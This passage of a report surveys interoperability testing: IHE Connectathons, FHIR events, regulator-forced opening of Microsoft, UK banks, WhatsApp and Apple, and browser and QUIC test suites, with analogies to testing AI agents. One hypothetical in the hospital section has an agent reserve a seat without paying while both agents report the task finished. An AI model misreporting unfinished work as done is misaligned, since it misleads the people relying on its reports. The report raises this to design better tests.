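Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), which a radiologists' society and a health IT association founded in 1997, writes specifications called *profiles*. A profile selects existing standards for one clinical task and settles many of the choices they leave open. Cross-Enterprise Document Sharing (XDS), one of the profiles vendors test most, lets a hospital find documents that other hospitals hold. It divides the work among roles called actors. A source publishes documents, a repository stores them, a registry keeps the index, and a consumer searches the index and fetches what it needs.

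IHE held its first testing event in 1999 and called it a Connectathon, a name Sun was already using for its NFS events. IHE-Europe has held one almost every year since 2001.

### One record system through the week

A vendor that wants to test a hospital record system as an XDS consumer registers for that role, and Gazelle, IHE's test management software, lists the matching tests. The organisers then look for roles with too few systems. IHE's *Connectathon Using Gazelle Test Management Only* gives three as the number normally required, and organisers drop profiles without enough partners. The figure was similar in 2007, when Versel's *IT Systems Attempt to Connect at Connectathon* reported that a vendor needed three other participants for each profile.

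Before the event, the vendor runs checks with IHE's tools. For some profiles, it uploads a machine-readable list of its product's features and has a validator check it, according to IHE's *Do_This_First tests*. The list resembles the questionnaire in OSI testing. The checks show that a team has prepared, but IHE's *Connectathon Test Process* warns that they are not full test suites.

During the week, each system gets a table with room for two people. The record system's engineers choose a test, Gazelle lists the possible partners, and the engineers walk to another vendor's table to arrange it. They run the test, attach screenshots and logs as evidence, and mark the test ready for review. A volunteer monitor picks it from a worklist, examines the evidence, and may ask for more work before accepting it. If the test exposes a fault, the engineers can change their software and run it again. Managers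 review the results each evening and grade each combination of profile and role.

At ETSI's Plugtests, the companies in a session agree on the result themselves, but at a Connectathon someone with no product in the test decides. This matters more when a message can be delivered correctly and still have the wrong meaning, because both vendors may accept an exchange that a clinician would reject.

Vendors value working out the cause of a problem together. Arsenal.it brought five companies to a Connectathon in Vienna before they connected 36 Italian hospitals. Claudio Saccavini of Arsenal.it told BioWorld that "it is rare that the problem is only on one side". In IHE's *Remote Connectathon Questionnaire Results Analysis*, 84% of 104 respondents named troubleshooting with partners as a benefit of meeting in person. Nearly all of them had attended before, so the survey probably missed people who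 had found the events useless.

Some events cannot supply enough partners. At Canada's 2026 Projectathon, a similar event for one country's specifications, participants completed 290 tests but ran only 91 of them with another participant's system, as Kwan (2026) reported in *2026 Pan-Canadian Projectathon Wraps!*

### Publishing only the passes

The managers first show their grades to the vendors privately. IHE North American Connectathon's *Connectathon Results Posted in Gazelle Test Management* (2021) lists the main grades. "Pass" means the vendor completed the required work, and "No Peer" means nobody had registered to play the other role. "Withdrawn" means the vendor gave up the test, and "Did Not Complete" means it did not finish with enough partners. Vendors had a week to contest a grade with evidence.

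IHE publishes only passing results, because a vendor may fail for reasons it cannot control. This protects vendors, but a hospital cannot tell a company that tried and failed from one that never tried. The published results also name the company but not the product or software version. If a company brings two scanners with similar functions, it gets one combined result.

IHE's *Connectathon Results* encourages vendors to advertise a pass, whereas Bluetooth SIG bans advertising based on its UnPlugFests. A pass also earns a seal valid for three years, although the vendor may change the software many times in that period. Buyers and conferences give vendors other incentives. In 2015 the European Commission endorsed 27 profiles that public health authorities could require when they buy equipment. According to IHE's *Connectathon Organization and Execution*, vendors must also test a profile before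 demonstrating it publicly at a conference.

Attendance in Europe has fallen since the pandemic, according to the anniversary brochure of IHE-Europe:

| Year | Place | Companies | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Charenton-le-Pont | 12 | 18 |
| 2010 | Bordeaux | 64 | 110 |
| 2019 | Rennes | 64 | 80 |
| 2025 | Vienna | 48 | 53 |

The brochure does not explain the decline, but vendors can now do some of the testing outside the event. Since 2021 IHE has run a service called SHARAZONE, where one vendor uploads medical images and another downloads them, tries to use them and reports back. It has 57 systems that create images and 29 that read them, and vendors have tested just over 200 of the 1,653 possible pairs.

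IHE-Europe's *From Vienna to Brussels* reports that participants in Vienna ran 2,081 tests and monitors verified 1,663 of them, or 80%. The other 20% could include runs that vendors abandoned or repeated, so they are not necessarily failures. The 80% is not comparable with ETSI's 92%, because in Vienna a monitor had to accept each run and vendors could keep trying. The 43 monitors verified an average of nearly 40 runs each, or about eight a day.

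### Testing the draft standard

HL7 has held its own Connectathons since 2012 for a newer standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). FHIR divides a health record into small units, such as one prescription or one test result, which programs request over the web. HL7 uses the events to test drafts of the standard as well as products. Developers build software from a draft, connect it to other developers' software, and tell the editors what was missing or unclear. To reach the second level of HL7's maturity scale, a part of FHIR must have worked between at least three independently developed systems, for instance at a Connectathon. IHE also checks its profiles for clarity, but the grades it publishes are for vendors.

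*Validation and Testing of Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources Standards Compliance* analysed results from FHIR test tools and found that servers scored better the more often their developers tested them. This was expected, since developers fix what the tests reveal. The result does not show that the servers also improved at things the tests left out. The study describes compliance as only a first step, because hospitals also have to agree on clinical terms and ways of working.

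Governments use FHIR events to prepare for new rules. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance, held a free online Connectathon with HL7. One track covered prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Health Samurai's *2026 CMS HL7 FHIR Connectathon* (2026) reports that the company's software for insurers rejected requests from other vendors' live record systems. On the second day the company's engineers relaxed the checks, and a request that had failed in the morning passed in the afternoon.

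Some of those rejections happened because the readable label sent with a code did not match it. The software now accepts such requests with a warning. This is usually sensible, because vendors word the same label differently. But if a sender chose the wrong code and the right label, the mismatch would be the only sign of the mistake, and someone might ignore the warning. Pressure to get a connection working during the event makes such trade-offs more likely.

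European developers tested draft specifications for shared health records in March 2026, at a Projectathon alongside the IHE event in Brussels. Xt-EHR's *Xt EHR Testing Hackathon Vitalis* (2026) describes two levels of difficulty, a minimal workflow and a realistic one with login checks and a patient search. While the vendors ran a workflow, a program between their systems copied each document to a separate tool that checked its content, much as van der Veer and Wiles had recommended for large systems. According to Ericsson Nikola Tesla's *Interoperability of our EHE products in practice* (2026), the company's team was the only one to complete the simple, realistic and imaging workflows.

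The US government has since moved to longer tests. Pennic (2026), in *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints*, reported in November that CMS and the federal health IT office, ONC, would have companies test prior authorisation before legal duties to share data electronically take effect in 2027. The tests take place in FHIRplace, the testing company Drummond's environment. Drummond (2026) also reports what failed and how participants fixed it, sorted by type of problem. IHE's public results leave out this information. However, Drummond sells the testing and chooses how to describe it.

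### How US certification differs

ONC has run a certification programme for health record systems since 2010. An approved laboratory tests each product against government criteria, mostly with software tools, so the programme is closer to conformance testing than a Connectathon is. A public list names each certified product and version. Medicare has paid hospitals less if they did not use certified systems, so vendors have had a much stronger reason to pass certification than to attend a Connectathon.

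Passing such a test may still be weak evidence that a system can exchange data with other vendors' systems. In Health Data Management's *Connectathon 2014* (2014), one critic complained that vendors ignored or poorly applied important standards, and that ONC's criteria and penalties were not strict enough. That year IHE's American branch and the laboratory ICSA Labs began offering a formal certificate for IHE profiles at the Connectathon.

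ONC later added Real World Testing, in which vendors report how their certified products exchange data once customers are using them. Handley, Farlese and colleagues (2025) reviewed these reports for five inpatient and five outpatient systems in *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate*. None of the older schemes for phones or wireless devices requires manufacturers to publish results from customers' sites. Some US exchange networks also require their own tests before a system can go live. *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* describes checks on document content, transport and security that use an adapted version of Gazelle.

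### What happened after vendors passed

No published study appears to have followed vendors from a Connectathon into hospitals to test whether a pass predicted working data exchange. IHE's reporting rules would make such a study difficult, since a researcher could not match a pass to the product and version that a hospital installed. The existing evidence concerns certified products and individual projects, and most of it suggests that successful exchange depends on local configuration.

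*Real World Performance of the 21st Century Cures Act* followed five US sites that wanted to use a FHIR interface for requesting data on whole groups of patients. Four had products certified for that interface. After choosing their patients, the sites took 2 to 119 days, 65 on average, to make a first successful request. Staff had to get access from several other teams and set up new configurations. They also found errors in the certified products' tools, which the vendors took time to fix. For most sites this was the first such project, so later ones may go faster.

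Inova, a hospital group in Virginia, joined ConnectVirginia, a network for sharing patient records. *Health Information Exchange Implementation* reports that Inova could produce test documents from two environments and chose the less convenient one, where the record system's vendor had to log in, enter the scenarios and start the run by hand for every test. Inova had also customised its record system heavily, and it received only conditional approval from the network.

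A Connectathon removes much of this variation in advance. According to IHE-Europe's *Preparatory tests*, the managers chose one encryption version and one set of ciphers for everyone at the 2024 events. Without that choice, vendors would lose much of the week to connection problems. But each hospital's security staff choose their own settings, so a pass cannot show how well a product will work with them.

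National figures also suggest that many hospitals have connections they don't use routinely. *Healthcare Interoperability After Go Live* cites ONC's finding that 70% of US hospitals engaged in all four kinds of electronic exchange in 2023, but only 43% did so routinely. Faulty products could be one reason, but staff may also lack time or have nobody useful to exchange records with.

### Messages that arrive and mislead

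Hospital systems resemble AI agents more than the other older cases do because their worst failures look like successes, whereas a dropped phone call is obvious. In the GLU example, Northside's system records that it sent a result and Southside's records that it received one, and only somebody who knows what Northside meant can see the mistake. A vague A2A skill such as "book travel" could cause the same problem if the agent offering it reserved a seat without paying and both agents reported that they had finished.

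A laboratory can look up a LOINC code, but an agent has no official list of meanings for an ordinary sentence, and the sentence's meaning may depend on an earlier conversation that the agent never saw. Unlike a record system, however, an agent can ask what the sender meant. A good test should therefore include unclear requests and count a sensible question as a correct response.

A host could model such tests on IHE's profiles. It would define one task, such as buying a refundable ticket under a price limit, assign the roles of buyer and seller, and list in advance the booking record, payment and refund terms as the evidence to check. A monitor would compare that evidence with the customer's original instructions, which the seller's agent would not have seen. Checking only the messages between the agents could miss a purchase that broke those instructions, just as checking only that a laboratory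 result contains a valid code could miss an error in the result.

The time needed for judging could limit this approach. Running ten tasks for each of the 380 ordered pairs among twenty agents would mean 3,800 runs. At the Vienna rate of about eight verified runs a day, one monitor would need 475 working days, and the developers might have released new versions long before then. A host would probably have another AI model judge most runs. If that model came from the same developer as one of the agents, it might misread an instruction the same way the agent did and pass the run.

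## 2004 to 2026: Laws and rulings that force rivals to interoperate

Most vendors in the earlier schemes wanted their products to work with other companies' products, or had large customers who insisted on it. A company that already has most of the customers may not want this, since a rival's product is less attractive if it cannot connect to its own. Inviting such a company to a plugfest achieves little. Regulators in the US and Europe have instead ordered dominant firms to open their systems, with mixed results.

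The US telephone network is an early example. AT&T, which ran most of it, banned customers from attaching equipment that AT&T had not supplied. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, which linked a two-way radio to a phone line. AT&T then made customers rent a protective device to connect other companies' equipment. In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration scheme to replace that device, under which any phone or answering machine could connect if tests had shown it to be harmless to the network.

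Harm meant injuring phone company staff, damaging equipment, disrupting billing or interfering with other people's calls. A phone that made its owner hard to hear could still pass, so these tests were much narrower than Europe's type approval for mobile phones. A regulator could limit a compulsory test for AI agents in the same way, for example by checking that an agent does not flood other companies' agents with requests and leaving buyers to judge how well it books a hotel.

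### Microsoft's documents on trial

By the late 1990s nearly all office PCs ran Microsoft's Windows. Sun Microsystems and others competed with Microsoft to sell work group servers, the shared machines that handle an office's files, printing and logins. Their servers had to communicate with Windows PCs using protocols that Microsoft kept largely to itself. Sun asked for the details in 1998, Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

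In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for this refusal, and gave it 120 days to offer complete and accurate documentation to anyone who wanted to build a compatible server. Microsoft tried to have the order suspended but lost that December. It then delivered documents, and the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a computer scientist from a list of candidates Microsoft had put forward, to judge their quality.

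Barrett reported in late 2005 that the documents were "totally unfit" and that a team trying to build a real product from them would be unable to proceed. A consultancy working for the Commission was also very critical. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million for the poor documents. It did not accept that Microsoft was complying until October 2007, after the company had also cut its licence fees. The Commission also penalised Microsoft for the earlier, higher fees, and that penalty was €860 million after an appeal.

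The US government's own case against Microsoft ended in a settlement that a judge approved in November 2002. Microsoft had to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with its servers, and a committee of three outside experts, with its own engineers, checked its compliance. The engineers built prototype programs from Microsoft's protocol documents, compared the documents with the messages that Windows machines sent, and logged the discrepancies for Microsoft to fix. By 2006 the problems were serious enough that Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documents. Court supervision was due to end in 2007 but lasted until May 2011.

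These tests reversed ISO's method. A rival's server had to work with the copies of Windows that customers already had, so the engineers treated Windows as correct and looked for faults in the documentation instead.

Both cases eventually helped competitors. In 2008 Microsoft put more than 30,000 pages of protocol documents on its website without charge. The developers of Samba, a free program that lets other computers act as Windows servers, had previously learned the protocols largely by studying captured messages. In December 2012, more than eight years after the Commission's order, they released a version that could run the central login server of a Windows network, and they credited Microsoft's documents and its help with testing.

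In 2007 an EU court upheld the order to disclose the protocols, but ruled that the Commission lacked the legal authority to make Microsoft pay for the trustee who acted as outside tester, or to give the trustee independent access to Microsoft's staff and source code. A regulator that wants to place a tester inside an AI company would need a law that clearly allows it.

### UK open banking

After an investigation of retail banking that ended in 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the nine largest banks to let other firms read a customer's account data and start payments, if the customer agreed. Rather than rely on the banks to document their own systems, it made them fund a separate body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, which wrote one specification for all nine. A trustee approved by the CMA ran the entity.

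The entity also supplied conformance tools for the banks' interfaces and separate tests of login security. A bank could submit its results to get a certificate, which the entity published. Budgeting apps and payment firms then used the same interfaces with real customers and could report the faults they found.

Only four of the nine banks were ready on time for the launch in January 2018. Some interfaces also had so many screens that customers gave up, a problem that tests of message formats could not detect. The entity responded with guidelines on the steps a bank could require of customers. The CMA could issue directions to a late bank but could not fine it, and by January 2023 only six banks had finished the original programme. Even so, the number of users passed 10 million in 2024.

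In 2021 an independent investigation criticised the entity's governance and treatment of staff, and the trustee resigned. A neutral host for AI agents would also need somebody to supervise it, even if competitors paid for it jointly.

### WhatsApp's terms and its few partners

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for very large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Article 7 requires a gatekeeper to connect its messaging service, free of charge, to any other messaging service that asks. So far this applies only to Meta, for WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger.

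The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out three stages. WhatsApp had to support messages and files between two people from March 2024 and group chats from September 2025, and it must add calls by September 2027. Meta has to publish a *reference offer* with the technical details and terms, and meet any reasonable request to interoperate within three months. As in the Microsoft cases, the specification comes from the company whose system the law is meant to open.

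A partner first signs a contract with Meta. According to Meta (2026), the partner's app must then use end-to-end encryption, so that only the sender and recipients can read messages. It can use the Signal Protocol, a well-regarded encryption method, or an equally secure method that Meta confirms is compatible. Meta prefers that the partner's app connect directly to WhatsApp's server, where Meta can look for signs of spam. Some partners wanted more control, so Meta also lets them place their own server in between, with extra security conditions.

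Meta's security concerns are partly reasonable. It can check a partner's encryption but not what the partner's app does with a message after delivery, so it can no longer guarantee that nobody else will read the message. However, Meta also decides whether a competitor's encryption is good enough. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that partners were tested extensively against WhatsApp's requirements before launch, but did not say who ran the tests. If Meta rejected a service, the service would have no neutral test result to use in disputing the decision.

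Few services have connected. BirdyChat, a work messenger, connected in November 2025, 20 months after the first deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the DMA, counts a second startup, Haiket, as launched in the same month, but in March 2026 Meta still described Haiket as being in advanced beta testing. Several established services had expressed interest but not connected. Signal and Threema, two privacy-focused services, had said in 2024 that they would not connect.

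WhatsApp opened group chats to third-party apps in Europe on 4 December 2026, and BirdyChat, now called Balsio, was the only one to support them (Stan, 2026, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*). According to GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here's what members share* (2026), a mixed group can have up to 20 people, and Balsio users can receive voice notes but not send them. Everyone in the group can see the WhatsApp members' phone numbers and the Balsio members' email addresses, even if they have never been in contact.

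Neither Meta's compliance report nor the Commission's review includes user numbers. BirdyChat had a waiting list of 50,000 when it opened fully in May 2026, which shows some interest but not how many people went on to use it.

One obstacle is that WhatsApp leaves third-party chats switched off until a user turns them on, as a reviewer for the Swiss retailer Digitec complained. If one in ten WhatsApp users had done so, a Balsio user with 40 friends on WhatsApp could reach about four of them. Meta argues that users should choose knowingly, because these chats come with weaker guarantees. That is a fair reason for a warning, but extra steps can drive many users away. The European Commission cites a developer of a rival iPhone app store that had a long installation process. The share of users who gave up during installation fell from 65% to 25% after Apple changed the process.

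### What Apple must open

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to give other companies free and effective access to the hardware and software features that their operating systems control. Companies disagreed about what that meant for the iPhone, so in March 2025 the Commission issued two decisions specifying what Apple must do. One lists nine features that devices such as watches and headphones need from an iPhone. The other governs how Apple handles requests from developers. Before issuing them, the Commission consulted the public and received 63 responses on the features and 51 on the process.

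By December 2025 Apple had opened several of the features, including easier pairing with nearby devices, better notifications and fast direct Wi-Fi connections. It had to open others during 2026, such as automatic audio switching and close-range file transfer.

The obvious test is to pair an iPhone with an Apple Watch, then with a rival's watch, and compare what each watch can do. The Commission's review describes monitoring and developer feedback, but no laboratory or shared test suite for making this comparison. A tester could compare AI agents on a dominant platform in the same way, by giving the platform owner's agent and a competitor's agent the same task and checking whether both can reach the same tools.

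The review counts interoperability requests. Apple received 102 between 9 May and the end of 2025, and its latest compliance report lists solutions for 22. Microsoft had released seven solutions for Windows. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 57 public requests for Android by March 2026 and had released no solutions. These figures are a poor measure of how open each system is, because some requests may be unreasonable and some of the requested features may already have been available.

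Apple challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court on 30 May 2025, and the Commission recorded no judgment in its April 2026 review. Apple lost a separate case on 8 July 2026, when the court upheld its status as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). That ruling did not settle the challenge to the nine features, but a win for Apple in the gatekeeper case would have removed the basis for applying Article 6(7) to the iPhone. Apple could still appeal the ruling on points of law.

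By April 2026 the Commission had also begun to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who wrote the specification | Who tested | What failure cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telephones | The FCC | Makers and laboratories, for harm to the network | No right to connect |
| Microsoft in the EU | Microsoft | Experts working for the Commission | €280.5 million for poor documents |
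| Microsoft in the US | Microsoft | The settlement's technical committee | More than three extra years of supervision |
| UK open banking | A body that the banks funded | Banks, using that body's tools | Directions from the CMA |
| WhatsApp | Meta | Tester not public, though Meta approves the encryption | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Apple | Apple, to the Commission's requirements | No named tester | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

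Large fines do not seem to be enough to make rivals interoperate. The CMA had the weakest penalty among the European cases, but open banking has millions of users. It helped that the body writing the specification had no system of its own to protect, and that the banks could run that body's tests before going live.

Demand probably also mattered. A budgeting app is of little use without data from the customer's bank, whereas anyone who wants to reach a friend on WhatsApp can install it for free. Six cases from such different markets can't show how much of the difference came from the testing.

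### Arguments for and against compulsion

Laws and rulings can open systems that would otherwise stay closed. AT&T and Microsoft both refused to cooperate voluntarily, and customers later gained a choice of telephones and servers. *European Court* (Budington, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls interoperability one of the best defences against monopoly because it lets users choose the application that suits them. Many smaller companies told the Commission that they wanted stronger rules, although some said that working out their rights under the current ones was expensive.

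Gatekeepers replied that interoperability is costly, raises security and privacy risks, and attracts less demand than regulators assume. They have an interest in saying so, but the last point has some independent support. A Commission study of whether social networks should have to interoperate found no clear demand from consumers or businesses, according to MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026). The study also warned that a mandate could entrench companies that were already strong. That could happen with messaging too, since people who can reach WhatsApp from a smaller app have less reason to persuade their friends to leave it.

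A mandate can also fix an interface too early. If a regulator had required AI developers to support A2A version 0.3, the developers would have had to choose between obeying the law and moving to the incompatible version 1.0. The UK order reduced this risk by requiring the banks to fund a body that could revise the specification and its tests as faults appeared. For agent protocols that still change from year to year, a law would probably work better if it named such a body rather than a particular version.

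## 2005 to 2026: Browsers and QUIC move to continuous public testing

A web page has to work in browsers from several companies, and its author usually has no contact with those companies. For years, authors wrote several versions of the same code to suit different browsers. Browser makers now run a large shared collection of tests on each other's browsers every day and publish the results. At most plugfests, by contrast, vendors test their products together for a few days and keep their failures private.

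### One page that every browser had to draw

In April 2005 the Web Standards Project, a group of web developers, published a single-page test called Acid2. Browsers that followed the relevant standards drew a yellow smiling face instead of a jumble of shapes. Acid3, published in March 2008, ran 100 small tests and displayed a score out of 100.

Anyone could open the page and see the result, so journalists used it to compare browsers. The developers of Opera and WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, raced to reach 100 on Acid3 and announced it within days of each other. (An engine is the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen.)

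The publicity got real bugs fixed, but each page tested only a small part of the standards. Engineers could raise a score by building just the part of a feature that the page used, and bugs elsewhere didn't lower it. Acid3 also tested SVG fonts, a way of describing letter shapes that Mozilla chose not to support in Firefox. A 2011 revision of the test removed some contested parts, including those fonts, and Firefox reached 100 without supporting them.

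### A test suite that rivals write together

Web Platform Tests (WPT) is an open collection of test files that the browser makers maintain together. It grew out of tests at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body. Sender (2024) reports in *WPT* that around 2010 each working group kept its own tests, some of which had no licence or no longer ran. Engineers had written many of them only to prove that a specification had two implementations, and had not updated them since.

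Opera wanted a shared test suite because its market share was so small that few web authors tested their pages in its browser. Its engineers sometimes changed Opera to match Microsoft's Internet Explorer while Microsoft was changing Internet Explorer to match other browsers. The suite gave both companies a fixed target.

Most WPT tests use one of two methods. In one, a script calls a browser function and compares the result with the one the specification requires. In the other, used for visual features, the browser draws two pages that should look identical, and a program compares the images. In a test of a new way to position a box, for example, one page uses the new method and the other places the same box with plain coordinates.

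Browser engineers write most of the tests while working on their own products. When a Chrome engineer adds a test, software copies it into WPT and then into the code of Firefox and Safari. Engineers there then find out whether their browsers fail it. By December 2024, WPT had 56,552 tests containing about 1.8 million smaller checks, called subtests.

The Interop Project's *Document how the dashboard scoring works* describes how often each browser runs the test suite. The experimental versions of Chrome and Firefox run the whole suite after every change to it, and those of Edge and Safari run it every three hours. The stable versions run it once a day. Each run takes one to three hours, and the results appear on a public website.

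WPT is a conformance suite, but its results also show a lot about interoperability because browsers don't connect to each other. They all read the same pages, so a new browser adds one run of the suite and no pairings to test. AI agents that exchange tasks do connect to each other, so a new agent also adds pairings.

The companies have no contract with each other. Engineers settle changes by consensus, and a small core team handles disputes. When the engineers discussed a public dashboard in 2017, some feared a repeat of the Acid tests. They expected the press to rank browsers, and companies to respond by contributing only shallow tests that their own browsers already passed. Sender, who works at the software consultancy Bocoup, suggested measuring how much worked in every browser, so that all the companies would gain together. Google paid Bocoup to build the system that runs the tests and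 publishes the results.

### Choosing what to fix each year

Engineers can't tell where to start from a suite with 1.8 million checks, so since 2021 the browser makers have agreed each year on a short list of features to fix. According to Willison, they called the project Compat 2021 and renamed it Interop in 2022. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla take part, along with Bocoup and Igalia, a consultancy that works on browser engines.

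Anyone can propose a feature, usually in September. WebKit's *Submit your ideas for Interop 2027* (2026) lists two essential criteria: a mature standard and the ability to test the feature automatically. The companies then rank the proposals. Under the Interop Project's draft rules for 2025, a proposal was accepted immediately if most companies ranked it highest and none ranked it lowest. It was dropped if most ranked it lowest, unless a company other than its sponsor ranked it highest. The group discussed the rest.

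For 2026 the group received more than 150 proposals and combined 33 of them into 20 *focus areas*, according to Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026). The focus areas include animations driven by scrolling and a newer way to stream data between a browser and a server. The group also chose four *investigations* into important subjects that it cannot yet test properly, such as accessibility.

This negotiation seems to matter as much as the tests do. Kardell (2024) reports in *Improving the WPT Dashboard* that when the six organisations ranked one year's proposals separately, no two had the same favourite. Without an agreement, each organisation would have worked through its own list, and web authors would have had to wait to use a feature until all six had reached it.

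### One browser's score and the shared score

A browser's score is the share of the chosen tests that it passes, averaged over the focus areas. The areas seem to count equally, because WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026* states that four of them make up 20% of the total. The *Interop score* is the share of tests that pass in all the browsers, and it can be much lower than any single browser's score. Suppose three browsers take ten tests:

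| Tests | Browser A | Browser B | Browser C | Pass in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| 7 | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| 8 and 9 | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| 10 | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The browsers average 77%, but a page author can rely on only four of the ten features to work in every browser. If B is fixed so that it passes test 7, its score rises to 90% and the shared score rises to 50%. If B is fixed to pass test 10 instead, its score also rises to 90%, but the shared score stays at 40% until C passes test 10 too.

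The shared score can't exceed the lowest browser's score. It also can't fall below 100% minus the sum of the browsers' failure rates, because failures reduce it most when no two browsers fail the same test. In the example, the failure rates are 20%, 20% and 30%, so the shared score must be between 30% and 70%. It is 40% rather than 30% because B and C both fail test 10.

Kardell gives a real example from tests of SVG, a format for drawings. Chrome and Edge each passed 166 of 191 tests (87%), Firefox passed 175 (92%) and Safari 132 (69%). Kardell counts only 52 of 189 tests (28%) as passing in every browser. That count must use a slightly different basis, because the four browsers had 125 failures between them, which would leave at least 66 of the 191 tests (still only 35%) passing in every browser.

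The scores rise quickly every year. WebKit's *Interop 2025* reports that during 2025 the shared score for experimental browsers went from 29% to 97%, with all four browsers at 99%. Mozilla gives a final shared score of 95%, probably for the released versions, with Chrome and Firefox at 99% and Edge and Safari at 98%. Those four failure rates add up to 6%, so the shared score would be about 94% if no two browsers failed the same test. The reported 95% is close to that, so the browsers mostly failed different tests.

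The shared score rose from 39% to 89% by late August 2026, according to Igalia's *Tell the Interop team what web features you want to see* (2026). On 3 September, Chrome and Edge scored 98%, Firefox 96% and Safari 92% (web.dev, *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027*, 2026). The score starts low each year because the group picks features on which browsers disagree, so a drop from 97% in December to 39% in January does not mean that anything broke.

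Microsoft switched Edge to Chrome's engine several years ago, so the four columns on the dashboard represent only three independent engines. The W3C also had too few independent implementations of Web SQL.

### What the scores leave out

A browser can score well on the tests and still behave differently from the others. Mozilla found this in two of the 2025 focus areas, including anchor positioning, which lets an author attach a label or menu to another part of the page. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the specification because their writers had copied the behaviour of one browser. Earlier, when only Chrome and Safari offered anchor positioning, Mozilla's Jake Archibald had tried it and got wildly inconsistent results even in simple cases. Mozilla delayed the features in Firefox while it reported the problems to the standards groups, which then clarified the specifications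 and improved the tests.

A test score also depends on how subtests are counted. In the anchor positioning tests, one file on how browsers read a single function contained 4,291 of the feature's 12,674 subtests. If every subtest counted equally, that function would make up about a third of the score, although few web authors would consider it a third of the feature.

The scores also cover only desktop browsers. *Interop 2025 must drop secret vetos*, by Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for browser competition, objects that most web traffic now comes from phones. The Interop group doesn't dispute the gap, and it made mobile testing an investigation in 2025 and again in 2026 because WPT cannot yet test things like how a page moves when an on-screen keyboard opens.

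Open Web Advocacy's main complaint is that each company in the Interop group can veto a proposal in private, without giving a reason. TechSpot's *Google is once again accused of snubbing the JPEG XL image format* reports that the group rejected JPEG XL, an image format, although it was the most requested feature for 2024. Open Web Advocacy wants the group to publish every vote and veto with the company's name. Microsoft (2026), which has a vote, also promised to push for "fewer behind-closed-doors blockers".

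A veto of some kind is hard to avoid in a project without contracts, because no company can make another assign engineers to a feature. Keeping the reasons for a veto secret is harder to defend, because publishing them would let web authors distinguish a feature that lacks good tests from one that a company finds commercially inconvenient. JPEG XL lacked tests, according to Mozilla, and in 2026 the group made it an investigation. Mozilla and Google are trying out a new decoder for it in their browsers.

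### QUIC: every client against every server

QUIC, a newer protocol that does much of TCP's work, had more than a dozen independent implementations by 2018, while the IETF was still writing the specification. Unlike browsers, these implementations have to connect to each other, and each may act as a client, which opens the connection, or as a server.

Researchers soon built automatic tests. *Observing the Evolution of QUIC Implementations* (Piraux, De Coninck and Bonaventure, 2018) tested public QUIC servers repeatedly over a semester. It found new features and also regressions, where something that had worked stopped working, which a single event would have missed. *Interoperability-Guided Testing of QUIC Implementations using Symbolic Execution* (Rath, Schemmel and Wehrle, 2018) used symbolic execution to examine how different implementations interact. This technique treats some of a program's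 inputs as unknowns and explores the paths the program could take for different values. The paper reported several bugs but concluded that efficient testing would need the programs to reveal more about their internal state.

According to IETF's *Automating interoperability testing to improve open standards for the Internet* (2020), most developers still tested by hand, and inconsistently. *Automating QUIC interoperability testing* (Seemann and Iyengar, 2020) presents the QuicInteropRunner, a program that runs interoperability tests on demand. Ten implementations already used it in their development.

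Each team packages its software in a container, which bundles everything the program needs to run, so the runner can start any client with any server on one computer. In a typical test, the client downloads some files. The runner checks that the files arrived intact and examines the recorded traffic to see whether the programs used the feature under test. A simulated network between the client and server can lose packets, corrupt them or stop delivering them for a few seconds, much like the faulty gateway in Postel's 1980 bake-off.

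The results form a grid with a row for each client and a column for each server. A small invented example shows how to read one:

| | Server P | Server Q | Server R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client P | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Client Q | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Client R | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The grid can help identify which product is at fault. Server R works only with its own client, so its developers should check R first. But R may follow the specification while P and Q share a mistake, so somebody also has to check the specification.

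If ten QUIC implementations each act as both client and server, there are 100 possible pairings, 90 of them between different teams' software. Running 15 test cases on each pairing takes 1,500 runs, which is far too many for engineers to do by hand at an event but easy for a computer to repeat every night. Automation therefore removes much of the concern about the number of pairings. It works because a program can check whether a file arrived. Judging whether one AI agent did what another asked is slower and less certain.

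An implementation can pass every test in the runner and still have much of its behavior untested. *Same Standards, Different Decisions* (2020), presented at the same workshop as Seemann and Iyengar's runner, compared 15 QUIC implementations on features such as congestion control and sending several files at once. It found large differences and some bugs, and concluded that most implementations were not yet fully validated.

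### Faults that appeared only in use

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. When version 1.3 was nearly ready, its designers found that parts of the Internet did not work with it, as Sullivan of the network company Cloudflare explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (late 2017).

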